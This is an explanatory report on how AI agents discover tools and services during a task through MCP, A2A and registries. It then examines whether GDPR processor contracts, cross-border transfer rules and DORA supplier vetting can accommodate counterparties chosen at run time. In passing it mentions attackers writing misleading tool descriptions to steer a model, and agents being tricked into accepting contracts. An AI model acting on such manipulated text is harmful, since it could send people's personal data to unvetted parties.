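# Approval in advance and AI agents that find their counterparties during a task

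## What is approval in advance, and how do agents find services nobody named?

Organisations usually decide in advance whom they will deal with. A company vets a supplier before signing a contract, and a bank checks a customer's name before opening an account. Many rules on data protection, procurement, trade and computer security rely on this approval in advance, which lawyers also call *ex ante* approval. It is a decision, made before any dealing, that the organisation may use a named counterparty. A counterparty is the other side of a deal. For an AI agent, this means any outside person or organisation whose tool, service or agent receives data, instructions or money from that agent.

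An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it plan, call tools, observe the results and repeat. Some agents can now find a service during a task, choose it and send it data within seconds. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and is responsible for it, may never have heard of the company that runs the service. How much that matters depends on what the approval was for, and an ordinary approval serves several purposes.

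### Six jobs in one signature

Suppose a firm of 200 people wants an outside company to run its payroll. Someone in finance first finds out who the supplier is, including its registered name, its country, and whether the company on the contract is the one that will run the software. Someone else checks whether the supplier is fit to hold salary and bank details, which may mean reading an audit report, asking where the servers are, and calling an existing customer. The two companies sign a contract that limits what the supplier may do with the data and settles who pays for a mistake. The firm tells its employees that another company will hold their bank details. It files the decision, with a date and the approver's name, where an auditor can find it three years later. It also makes sure it can end the arrangement, through a notice clause and login credentials that it can cancel.

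Approval has six functions: identifying the counterparty, assessing it, binding it to terms, notifying those entitled to know, recording the decision, and allowing revocation. No statute lists all six together, and different bodies of law emphasize different ones. A sanctions check is mostly about identity, whereas the rules on personal data also require a contract and notice.

The six functions are separate, though the payroll case makes them look like a single act because one file and one signature cover them all. A firm can know who a supplier is and have no contract with it, or hold a complete log of payments to a company whose owner it never established. Some of the functions depend on others. A firm cannot bind a party it has not identified, and if it kept no record, it will not know what there is to revoke.

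In the payroll case, a fortnight of checking is reasonable because the firm spreads the effort over ten years of monthly pay runs. The same checking would be absurd for a service that an agent will use once, for a few cents. The firm approved its supplier for payroll, so if the supplier adds a pension-advice product next spring, somebody has to decide whether the old approval covers it.

### The agent loop, and where discovery enters it

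The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) broadly defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal, in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote at Gradient Institute for the Australian government, uses a stricter definition. It counts a system as an agent only if it runs a loop of planning how to make progress on the task, acting with the tools it has, and observing the outcome.

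They divide an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The language model plans. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back to the model, and a deployer can build approval checkpoints into the harness. The scaffold gives the model its particular tools, memory and services. An agent usually acts on an outside service through a tool call, a structured request to software that another organisation often runs.

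*A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes looking for a new tool as one more kind of action in the agent's loop. The survey, by a group at Ericsson, is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. When the agent finds its present tools insufficient, it queries a discovery source, adds the results to its working set and carries on. The same source can be used before the task, when the software reads a list at start-up, or during it. In run-time discovery, the agent finds and chooses a tool, service or other agent during the task instead of at configuration. A person can read a configuration file before anything happens, but can check a run-time choice beforehand only if somebody has built in a step for doing so.

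The lookup can be short. Jiménez, Feng and colleagues describe a demonstration in *Agent Discovery Landscape* that they prepared for the IETF's July 2026 meeting in Vienna. It uses two agents, Alice and Bob, and a directory. Alice fetches a file that gives the directory's paths, looks Bob up, and has the information it needs after two hops.

Lloyd Jones's *Agentic Tool Sovereignty*, published on the European Law Blog in 2025, gives a fuller example. A recruitment system in Paris is evaluating a job applicant. In under five seconds, it calls a psychometric service in the United States, a verification service in the United Kingdom, a skills platform in Singapore and a salary tool in Switzerland. Both the scenario and its timing are hypothetical, but they illustrate how an agent could deal with four counterparties in four foreign legal systems too quickly for anyone to sign anything. Jones argues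 that EU law copes badly with such agents, a view that Donnelly partly accepts in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*.

### One discovery, message by message

Two open standards define the messages. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, covers how an agent lists and calls tools on a server. The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, covers how one agent describes itself to another and accepts work. MCP's current revision, dated 28 July 2026, changed the start of the exchange so much that older descriptions are misleading.

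Suppose the Paris system needs to test the applicant's working style and has no psychometric tool. It first needs the address of one. As Jimenez and colleagues point out, MCP's base protocol has no means of finding servers, so somebody configures the client (the agent's side of the connection) with addresses or launch commands. Serra (2026) made the same complaint in March, in *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, and proposed a fixed web address at which any domain could announce its server.

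So the agent searches elsewhere, on the open web or in a registry (a directory of servers or agents). A registry query may not reach the registry itself. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes MCP client programs that poll the official registry, keep a copy and answer from the copy.

Standards groups are trying to make this first step easier. *AI Catalog* describes a single machine-readable list in which a publisher can enter MCP servers, A2A agents and other items. A draft scheme, explained in specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, would put such a list at a fixed path on each domain. According to Model Context Protocol, a working group is also defining a "server card", a standard description that clients could fetch. Proof of identity is optional in the catalogue format, and a plain list of entries meets its lowest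 level of conformance.

Once the client has a server's address, it can send a `server/discover` request, which returns information about that server and does not find new ones. The client may also skip this request. The reply gives the protocol versions the server supports, the kinds of feature it offers, the name and version of its software and, optionally, guidance for the language model. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) cautions that the server reports its own name and that nothing in the protocol verifies it, and tells clients not to rely on the name for security decisions.

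A client learns what a server offers from the reply to `tools/list`, which gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema that formally states the parameters the tool expects. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of `get_weather`, whose one required parameter is a location. An entry for a psychometric tool would have the same structure, but its parameters would be a set of answers and perhaps a CV. The server's operator writes all of this information. The reply has no field for the operator's legal name, its country or what it does with the data afterwards. Operators may add annotations about how a tool behaves, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a client can't rely on them to assess a server it has just found.

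The model then picks. It reads the descriptions as text and selects the tool that seems to fit the need, so wording that the seller chose does much of the work that a purchasing questionnaire used to do. (Attackers can exploit this with descriptions that they write to mislead the model.)

The last message, `tools/call`, carries the data. It holds the tool's name, the arguments, and a block of metadata with the protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally the client's name. The sample call in the project's announcement of the new revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), is a search for the word "otters" from a client named my-app. A call with an applicant's test answers has the same form. The counterparty's server can return a result, or it can first ask for more information than the agent sent, and the client then repeats the call with that information added. The maintainers recommend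 that a person always be able to refuse a call, but they do not require it.

In earlier revisions of the Model Context Protocol, client and server opened with a handshake. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records its removal. Each request is now self-contained, and a client may begin with a tool call. A deployer who had hoped to run a check at the moment of connection must now check individual requests instead. The same revision makes this somewhat easier by requiring requests over the web to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, where a company's gateway can read them without opening the body of the message.

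Of the six functions, this exchange best provides the record, because every message is structured and a client can log it. It offers some material for an assessment, but all of it comes from the seller. It gives only a claimed name for identity, and the messages have no standard place for terms. Revocation means only that the client stops calling the seller, which does nothing about data already sent.

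A2A uses a different document, the agent card, which an agent's operator publishes at a fixed path on its own domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. Another agent can fetch the card without a directory if it knows the domain. Otherwise it needs a registry or a configured address, and A2A's *Agent discovery* says the protocol defines no standard interface for registries. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields as a name, a description, a version, the addresses and transport formats on offer, the agent's capabilities, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its skills, each with a description and tags. The provider's identity, the security schemes and the digital signatures are optional, so a card can meet the standard without naming the organisation behind it.

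*A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes what happens next. The calling agent reads the skills to decide whether to send work. Ghumare says the examples under each skill are closer to product copy than to documentation. The calling agent then sends a message made of parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The receiving agent may answer at once or open a task with an identifier and a state such as working, completed or waiting for more input. It returns any output from the task as an artifact. In Ghumare's example, a planning agent hands a driving route to a vendor's agent "it has never met".

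A2A also treats the other agent as opaque. The caller sees a card, a task number and a series of states, but not the other agent's tools, model, memory or plan. It knows what it asked for and what it got but, unlike with an MCP tool, it doesn't know which function its request invoked.

### Five degrees of discovery

Cases in which an agent finds a service at run time differ a good deal in how much the deployer had decided beforehand. The table sorts them into five degrees, with examples adapted from Jones's scenario.

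| Degree | What the agent finds | What the deployer settled beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A new tool on an approved server | The operator and the server | The approved US psychometric server adds a tool that scores video interviews |
| Two | A new server from an approved catalogue | The catalogue and its rules of entry | The agent takes a UK verification server from a list that the firm's software vendor maintains |
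| Three | A server from an open registry | At most, which registry to search | The agent finds the Singaporean skills platform in a public directory |
| Four | A website or API whose operator does not know that an agent is using it | That the agent may use the web | The agent types the applicant's job title and age into a Swiss salary calculator |
| Five | An onward call that the counterparty's own agent makes | At most, the first counterparty | The skills platform's agent sends the CV to a translation service |

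Degree one is a faster version of the pension-advice problem. The identity and the contract still hold, but the assessment may not, because the reviewer approved only the tools listed at the time. MCP is designed for tool lists that change. A server can notify subscribed clients of a change, and each list carries a hint about how long it stays fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

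At the second degree, the deployer approves a catalogue and leaves the choice of servers to its keeper, so the value of the approval depends on what the keeper checked. Jimenez and colleagues distinguish several arrangements of this kind, including a bundled set that an application's provider selects, a corporate network whose administrator controls the list, and a consortium whose members share registrations under mutual agreements. The consortium is close to the third degree because a member's agent may find an agent that another member has just registered and that nobody at the deployer has looked at, although both organisations have accepted common rules.

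With an open registry, even that common ground may be missing. Registries differ in what an entry proves, and in the weakest ones it proves only that someone published it. Jimenez and colleagues add that an agent can also discover tools by reference, following pointers from a tool it found in its first search to further tools. The set of possible counterparties then grows while the task runs, so no one could have listed them all at the start.

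Degree four needs no agent protocol, so there is no card or tool list. The agent drives a browser or sends a request to a public API, and any terms the operator wrote were for human visitors or programmers. The operator cannot easily tell the agent from a person, so it has no reason to treat the visit as the start of a supplier relationship. The deployer may also overlook the relationship, because the traffic looks like browsing from inside the company.

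An onward call differs from following a reference because the deployer's agent does not make the call and may never learn of it. This is normal in A2A because its agents are opaque to one another, and Ghumare expects an A2A agent to call MCP servers to get its work done. Even a counterparty that the deployer approved carefully can make onward calls. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the parties share: a single organisation, a federation under agreed rules, or an open environment with no central authority. One onward call can move data from a single organisation into an open environment.

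### How common is it?

The best measurements are of the supply of tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gathered public MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery, a large registry, and used a language model to remove entries that were not really servers. Of 73,338 possible servers, 19,388 remained, and they offered 177,436 tools. The number of tools had grown 36-fold in thirteen months, from about 4,888 in January 2025. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper from November, still uses this February 2026 count, so the true number at the end of 2026 is probably a good deal higher.

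AI now helps write much of this supply. Stein looked for traces of AI assistance in each server's first month, such as commits naming a coding agent as co-author or configuration files for such agents. The share of new servers with these traces rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The method undercounts AI assistance because it misses unlabelled help. It also counts a server on the basis of a single trace, so the 62% figure doesn't show how many servers an AI wrote outright. People who review suppliers by hand therefore have more to review, from a supply whose growth depends less and less on human labour.

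Stein also found that only 8,469 of the tools, just under 5%, are on "official" servers, which public lists mark as the work of legally registered companies such as PayPal or Stripe. Those servers account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads that Stein could trace. But most of the tools an agent might find in an open search lack that mark of the publisher's identity.

Figures for registry sizes in 2026 are rougher. Stein's final dataset has 2,437 servers from Smithery, and Stein estimates that the official MCP registry was about a tenth the size of Smithery in February. By May, Smithery listed more than 7,000 servers and another directory, MCPMarket, more than 10,000, according to *MCP Server Cards* by dealwork.ai, a marketplace with an interest in the matter. The lists may well overlap, and neither total shows how many entries work. The protocol itself is heavily used. Forte Group's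 *MCP Grows Up and Goes Stateless* puts downloads of the main MCP software kits at close to half a billion a month.

These figures don't count discoveries. A download is an installation, and in Stein's typical case a developer types a command to add a named server to a coding agent, which is configuration in the old sense. The downloaded program also runs on the deployer's own machine, so it brings in a counterparty only if it sends data to an outside party. The download figures mostly omit remote servers, which are always outside parties, and the ready-made connectors in products such as Claude. Tools that an agent writes for itself during a task would also leave no trace in public repositories.

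Nobody has published how many deployed agents choose from an open set of services and how many from a fixed one. The closest figure comes from a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, in which 68% limited their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. That measures how long an agent runs alone, but an agent can encounter a service nobody named as early as its second step.

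MCP clients read their servers from configuration files, and the standards that would let an agent find a server by itself were still drafts in mid-2026. From this indirect evidence, most MCP use probably involves fixed sets of servers, and the usual surprise is a new tool on a known server. The company does not always choose the servers in a fixed set. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that many clients also read a server list stored inside a code repository, where whoever wrote the repository chose the servers.

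Servers that give an agent general powers, such as control of a browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the sixteen months of Stein's data. An agent with a browser can reach any public site without a registry, a card or a tool list. When agents deal with parties that nobody named, they probably do so more often on ordinary websites than through the registries that the standards groups are building, though this is a guess.

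## Can personal data go to a recipient chosen during the task?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may sometimes send personal data to a business that its agent has just found. The company must meet conditions on its relationship with the recipient, even if both are in the same city. If the recipient is outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the company must also meet a separate set of conditions for transfers outside the area.

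The relationship rules depend on who is a controller and who is a processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In Jones's example of the Paris recruitment system, the employer is the controller of the applicant's data and the agent is part of its equipment. Ana Beduschi takes the same view in a study that the University of Exeter summarised in *Agentic AI tests the limits of data protection law, study finds*. She argues that agents are sophisticated tools and that the people or companies that deploy them remain the controllers. The employer is therefore as responsible for a recipient that its agent picked as for one that a recruiter picked.

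### What role does the new service have?

The AEPD determines a service's role by asking what role the same outside company would have if the employer used it without any automation. Its February 2026 guidance goes through the typical cases.

A service has no role in data protection law if an agent uses it to look up opening hours or a share price and it cannot link the request to a person, or if it translates a text that contains no personal data. A service becomes a processor if it keeps data about the user to preserve the context of earlier exchanges, or if it receives personal data to do part of the employer's own work. In other cases both sides are controllers. The AEPD's example is a clinic whose agent sends an insurer data about treatment that the insurer covers.

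An agent has trouble telling whether an unfamiliar service is a processor or a controller, because that depends on what the service does with the data after the call, and an MCP tool list has no field for that. A psychometric firm that scores a test and deletes the answers is a processor. If it keeps the answers to recalibrate its test, it has chosen that purpose itself and is a controller for it. *Engineering GDPR compliance in the age of agentic AI*, from the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, warns that the same plugin may be a processor on one call and a controller on the next.

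Published terms of service often address this point, and a language model can read them in seconds. The AEPD counts agents that keep checking suppliers' terms as a privacy-enhancing technology. But terms only record what a company promises, and regulators assign roles according to what it actually does with the data.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reached a similar position in its January 2026 report, *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*. The report lists the division of controller and processor responsibilities along the supply chain among the new risks, and holds that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. It is a forward look at the technology, not formal guidance, so it does not settle how deployers should classify services they have never heard of.

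### The contract that a processor needs

If the recipient is a processor, Article 28 of the GDPR allows the controller to use it only if it gives "sufficient guarantees" of lawful and secure handling. The controller must also have a contract, or another binding legal act, that sets out the subject, duration and purpose of the work, the types of data and the people concerned. It must require the processor to follow documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, delete or return the data at the end, and accept audits.

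The contract must be in writing, but an electronic form is enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the national authorities' joint body, accepts a supplier's standard terms as long as the controller has examined them. So an agent could, in principle, accept a published data processing agreement in under a second. National contract law would determine whether that acceptance binds the employer. The AEPD treats this ability mainly as a danger. It warns that an agent might enter into a contract or give consent by mistake, because of an attack, or just to get into a news site, and it wants some control over any such act.

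Even if the click is valid, it only forms a contract. Somebody still has to judge whether the seller's guarantees are sufficient, and the only information available during the task is what the seller wrote about itself.

Processors often use other companies, called sub-processors, and need the controller's prior written authorisation to do so. A specific authorisation covers one named company. A general authorisation lets the processor add or replace companies, but the processor must tell the controller about each intended change and give the controller a chance to object. The GDPR sets no period for objecting, though commercial contracts commonly allow 30 days. The processor must also impose the same data protection duties on the sub-processor, and it remains liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

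These rules fit badly with the onward call. Suppose the employer has properly contracted with a skills platform as its processor, and the platform's agent finds a translation service during a task and sends it the CV. The platform has then added a sub-processor. A general authorisation doesn't cover the addition, because the employer had no notice and no chance to object.

Under EDPB Opinion 22/2024, from October 2024, controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however long the chain and however low the risk. Processors should supply these details unprompted and keep them current. Other checks are more flexible. How thoroughly a controller must verify guarantees depends on the risk, and it need not routinely collect every contract down the chain. Identity is therefore the least flexible part of the relationship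 rules, and it is also what A2A's opaque agents are least likely to reveal.

The EU's AI Act does not make up for a missing contract. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the Act has no mechanism to compel tool providers to cooperate when an agent selects them during a task, and that one of its recitals only encourages suppliers to help.

The employer does not need an Article 28 contract if the recipient is a controller in its own right. It still needs a lawful basis for the disclosure and must disclose only what the purpose requires. A one-off disclosure to another controller is therefore easier to arrange quickly, but the employer has less say over the data afterwards. Some pairs of controllers do need written terms. Covington's *Navigating the increasing complexity of controller to controller terms* (2026) traces this need to the nature of the relationship, as with joint controllers,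 and to the rules on cross-border transfers.

### What the border rules require

Chapter V of the GDPR covers transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area. The EDPB defines a transfer as a controller or processor subject to the GDPR disclosing personal data, or making it available, to another controller or processor in such a country. So the agent has to determine which country the recipient is in. A server's network address is poor evidence of that, because a Singaporean company can rent a server in Frankfurt.

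The easiest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country, or a scheme within it, protects personal data well enough. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* describes the effect: data can flow there without any further safeguard, as if they had stayed inside the EU. For most countries on the list, the sender needs to know the recipient's country and nothing else about it. (A few decisions, such as Canada's, cover only some organisations.)

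Without an adequacy decision, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that the Commission issued in their present form in June 2021. They come in four modules, according to whether each side is a controller or a processor. The parties may not rewrite the clauses, but they must fill in the annexes. Annex I gives each party's name, address, contact person and role, with a signature and date. It also describes the data and the purpose and frequency of the transfers. Annex II describes the recipient's security measures in specific terms.

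The clauses also require a transfer assessment, which follows from the Court of Justice's *Schrems II* judgment of 2020. In 2015 the Court had struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement for data flows to the United States. In *Schrems II* it struck down the next arrangement, Privacy Shield, because US surveillance practices fell short of EU standards on privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts. The Court left the standard clauses in place but required exporters to check whether law and practice in the destination allow the recipient to honour them. If they don't, the exporter must add protection or stop the transfer.

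A company can prepare the part of this assessment that concerns the country months ahead, but another part concerns the particular recipient. Clause 14 directs the parties to consider the type of recipient, the length of the processing chain, the number of companies involved, where the data will sit and any intended onward transfers. They must document the result and show it to the regulator on request. An agent that receives only a task number and a series of states has almost none of this information.

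The clauses restrict onward transfers too. A processor outside the EEA may pass data to a third party only on the exporter's documented instructions. If that third party is also outside the EU, it must normally agree to be bound by the clauses, be in a country with an adequacy decision, or offer some other recognised safeguard.

The Commission wrote the modules for processors to satisfy Article 28 as well, so a single signed set of clauses can cover both the transfer abroad and the contract that Article 28 requires with a processor. An adequacy decision covers only the transfer, so the Article 28 contract is still needed.

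| Step | What the employer must know | Can software complete it during the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Check a national adequacy decision | The recipient's country | Yes |
| Check the US participant list | The company's legal name and the data it has covered | Yes |
| Assess the destination's law | The country | Only by looking up an assessment made earlier |
| Assess the recipient's own circumstances | The recipient and its onward chain | No |
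| Conclude standard contractual clauses | Named parties, who sign | Only if the recipient signed earlier |
| Conclude an Article 28 contract | The named processor | It can accept standard terms, but a check of the guarantees takes longer |
| Let a processor add a sub-processor | The named sub-processor | No, because of the notice period |

### Four services, four countries

For the psychometric service in the United States, the answer depends on whether the service is on a public list. The 2023 adequacy decision covers only the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, not the country as a whole. Under the framework, American companies publicly commit to a set of privacy principles, and the Department of Commerce lists them. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that the framework had more than 3,700 participants by November 2026.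 An agent or a gateway can check the list in seconds.

The lookup has to match a legal entity, though, and an MCP server's self-reported name is unverified. The list also shows whether a company's certification covers human resources data. The framework's text on such data refers to past and present employees, so it is unclear whether it covers job applicants. A cautious employer would accept only a company whose certification includes human resources data.

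If the psychometric firm is on the list, the employer may send the data to the United States, but it still needs a contract with the firm. Under the framework's principles, a European controller must always have a contract when it sends data to a processor, whether or not that processor takes part in the scheme. If the firm is not on the list, the employer needs signed clauses and an assessment. In July 2023 the EDPB advised that the new American safeguards on surveillance protect all data sent from the EU, whichever transfer tool the exporter uses, so exporters can draw on the Commission's analysis for the part of the assessment that covers the country.

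A check that finds the recipient on the list might not stay valid for long. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which lets the President remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the framework against companies, and the European Commission had relied on FTC members' protection from removal. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, the EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), asked the European Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the adequacy decision. Duball reports that a European Commission official told a conference in November that the assessment was continuing, and that the official's American counterpart saw no practical effect.

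A separate challenge is already before the Court of Justice. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. According to the notice on EUR-Lex, he is asking the Court of Justice to annul the adequacy decision. Max Schrems, whose cases ended both earlier arrangements, was drafting a further complaint in August.

As of November 2026 the framework remained in force, but its predecessor ended on the day of the judgment, with no grace period. After a similar ruling, software that checks the adequacy decision's status before every call would block the next call, while a company that reviews its suppliers once a year might go on sending data for months.

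Sending data to the verification service in the United Kingdom is simpler because the Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decision in December 2025. The decision runs until 27 December 2031, according to the European Commission (2025), and allows the transfer without further safeguards. The employer may still need an Article 28 contract, depending on the service. A firm that checks diplomas on the employer's instructions is probably a processor, in which case the employer needs a contract with it. A public body that answers queries from its own register is a controller, and the AEPD treats access to such a register as a communication between controllers.

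Singapore has no adequacy decision. *Singapore–EU Data Transfers*, from the compliance vendor Legiscope, checked the Commission's list on 30 July 2026 and found that Singapore had never held one. The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement, in force since February 2026, is not an adequacy decision. The European Commission's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026) describes commitments on personal data and a ban on unjustified requirements to keep data within a country, but it also explains that the agreement expressly lets both sides keep their measures to protect personal data. The skills platform therefore needs signed clauses and an assessment before the agent sends it a CV, so an agent that has only just found the platform has to stop the call.

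Switzerland is on the European Commission's list, and the Commission kept its adequacy decision in force after reviewing eleven older ones (Digital Watch, *European Commission maintains adequacy decisions for data flows to 11 countries*). The salary tool, by contrast, may need no personal data. If the agent asks what an accountant with ten years' experience earns in Lyon, and the site cannot link the query to anyone, the tool falls into the AEPD's category of services with no role. If the agent pastes in the whole CV to get a more precise answer, the tool is probably a processor, and the employer has no contract with it.

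So the British and Swiss calls can cross the border at once, the American one can if the company is properly listed, and the Singaporean one cannot. The contractual position is worse, because the American and Singaporean services are probably processors, the British one may be, and the employer has signed nothing with any of them.

### Telling the applicant and keeping records

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the employer to tell applicants in its privacy notice which recipients, or categories of recipients, will get their data, and to mention any transfer abroad and the safeguard that covers it. Because categories are enough, the employer can write "providers of psychometric tests in the United States" without knowing which one the agent will pick. The AEPD is stricter and expects the employer to tell people who the recipients are when an agent adds any that were not originally foreseen.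 The European authorities also chose transparency duties as the theme of their joint enforcement action for 2026, which makes a vague notice riskier than usual.

In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a person who requests access to their data is entitled to know the identity of the recipients, not just their categories, unless the controller cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. An employer whose agent chose the recipient must therefore be able to reconstruct the choice if an applicant asks months later. The employer must also pass on any correction or erasure to each recipient, unless that proves impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

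Article 30 also requires an internal record of processing that lists the categories of recipients and the countries to which data go. The AEPD goes beyond this minimum and expects the controller to design and document the data flows and to identify the third parties and their roles for every system involved. Logged tool calls supply part of this information, but a web address and a server's claimed name aren't enough to answer an access request. Somebody has to add the operator's legal name and country, which are much easier to find before the call than afterwards, when the operator may have taken the site down.

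### Ways to avoid the signature

Article 49 allows some transfers without an adequacy decision or standard contractual clauses, though these derogations suit some agents better than others. The EDPB's guidelines accept that a travel agency may send a client's details to a foreign hotel, because it cannot otherwise carry out its contract with the client. An agent that finds and books a guesthouse in Singapore for a traveller is in much the same position. The guesthouse is also a controller, so Article 28 does not require a contract with it. Such an agent can therefore lawfully send personal data to a recipient it found during the task, in a country without an adequacy decision.

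The recruitment system could hardly use the same derogation, because the employer can assess an applicant without a skills platform in Singapore. Transfers under this derogation must also be occasional, and the system would make one for every candidate. Explicit consent is also a poor fit because it must be specific and informed, and in the EDPB's view people handing over their data cannot consent to a transfer that nobody has yet planned. An applicant may also feel unable to refuse. The last resort, a "compelling" legitimate interest, covers only non-repetitive transfers that concern a limited number of people, and the controller must notify the regulator of each one. Under any of these derogations, the controller still needs a contract with a recipient that acts as its processor.

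Codes of conduct and certification look more suitable. Under Article 46, a recipient abroad can join an approved code or obtain a certificate, and then make binding commitments to apply its safeguards. *Relational Trustworthiness for Cross Border Data Flows* treats certification and standard clauses as ways for companies in different regions to converge on common practices without waiting for their governments. A scheme could publish its members in a form that software can query, as the Data Privacy Framework does, so that an agent could also check recipients in countries with no adequacy decision. But companies use codes and certification far less than the standard clauses, so an agent searching today would seldom find a service that has joined a code or obtained a certificate. The exporter must still consider the destination's law. Under Article 28, code membership or a certificate counts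 only as evidence of sufficient guarantees, and the contract is still necessary.

The standard clauses include an optional provision, Clause 7, that lets a new company join with the agreement of the existing parties. The company completes the annexes and signs the list of parties. The clause does not specify how the existing parties give their agreement. An employer could sign one set of clauses with ten skills platforms, admit an eleventh later, and let its agent choose among them during a task. The employer would not need to negotiate a new contract each time, but the assessment would still be required, and the clauses would not cover a platform that had not yet signed. Approval would take place when a platform joined, so the agent would be choosing among companies already under contract with the employer.

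The remaining option is to send no personal data. The AEPD gives the example of an employer that needs to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The employer could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list, or might even use a cryptographic technique that reveals only the answer. In the recruitment case, the agent could send the psychometric firm a set of answers under a random code and keep the name in Paris.

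It is unsettled how far coding the data reduces the employer's legal duties. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025) the Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot work out whom they concern. But the Court also held that the duty to inform people about recipients depends on the sender's position at the time of collection. Since the sender can always reverse the code, the employer should still mention the psychometric firm in its notice. It is less clear whether Chapter V and Article 28 apply when the data are anonymous for the recipient, and a careful employer will treat coding as a safeguard until regulators settle the point. If the data are personal, coding still helps with the transfer assessment. Under the EDPB's recommendations after *Schrems II*, it is effective protection against foreign surveillance if only the exporter keeps the key and the authorities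 cannot identify people by other means.

For stripping to work in practice, the employer also needs a filter outside the model that inspects what leaves, because the agent composes the arguments of each call and MCP lets a server request more information before it answers. Removing names may not be enough. If a CV shows that someone ran the only lighthouse museum in a small Breton town, a web search will reveal the name.

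### Is the conflict structural?

Jones argues that the transfer rules are structurally incompatible with choosing a recipient at run time, because they rely on a known recipient and an assessment made before the data leave. PrivacyEngine, a privacy compliance company, similarly says that controllers are expected under Chapter V to identify recipients, destinations and onward transfers with reasonable certainty, and that an agent that picks its own tools may in effect pick the transfer route.

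Jones is right about the standard clauses. They require named parties, signatures and an assessment of the recipient, and faster software will not produce these for a company that has never heard of the employer. But the claim is too broad for Chapter V as a whole. A national adequacy decision usually depends only on the country, a recipient can be checked against the American list in seconds, and the derogation for contracts can cover a hotel that nobody chose in advance. Many calls also contain no personal data.

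The AEPD applies the ordinary rules to agents and sees no need for new ones, which seems to contradict Jones, but in practice its guidance comes close to his position. A controller that builds its own agent can configure which services the agent may reach, and the AEPD recommends lists for this. The controller should also examine each service's terms, retention periods and transfers, and consider alternatives. If the guarantees of Chapter V of the GDPR are missing, the AEPD advises redesigning the agent or choosing another. The rules still work because the controller gives up open discovery for the data that need protection. Jones counts that as a failure of the law, while the AEPD regards it as ordinary compliance. Beduschi, of the University of Exeter, also considers the GDPR an appropriate baseline but would add continuing oversight that can stop an autonomous process.

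The AEPD is one national authority, and others may read the same articles differently. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026) called the AEPD's text the first detailed guidance of its kind, and noted that most organisations' data protection arrangements were not designed for agents. The IAPP article suggests adapting them with a registry that works out each service's role at run time and links it to contractual terms, the transfer route and transfer tools checked beforehand. An agent could then choose quickly among known parties, but somebody would have to agree the contracts before the task began.

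Jones also understates the scope of the problem by focusing on transfers. If the agent in Paris sent the CV to a newly found processor in Lyon, Chapter V would not apply, but the employer would still need an Article 28 contract and sufficient guarantees from the processor.

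## Can an agent use a supplier that nobody has vetted?

Other laws besides the GDPR require a contract with a supplier. Banks and hospitals have their own rules, some of which address other risks, such as a payment system stopping because a software company went bankrupt. Whether these rules apply to a single call by an agent depends mainly on how each one defines a supplier. US health data rules cover even one disclosure. US banking guidance probably covers a single call too, but a bank may have to do very little to follow it. The EU's rules for financial firms may not cover an isolated call.

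### What a bank does before it signs

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms since January 2025. It governs their use of outside technology (ICT) services. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that a company that supplies an agent to a bank may itself count as an ICT supplier. If so, many of the bank's obligations apply to it through its contract with the bank.

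Under Article 28 of DORA, the bank must first decide whether the service would support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. It then assesses the risks, including the risk of depending too heavily on one supplier, and investigates whether the supplier is suitable. It may sign only with a supplier that meets appropriate information security standards.

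Article 30 sets the minimum contents of the contract, which must be in writing. It must name the countries where the supplier will provide the service and process the data, and require the supplier to give notice before changing them. It must also cover the return of data if the supplier becomes insolvent, help after a security incident, and notice periods for termination. For a critical or important function, the bank also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it without interrupting business.

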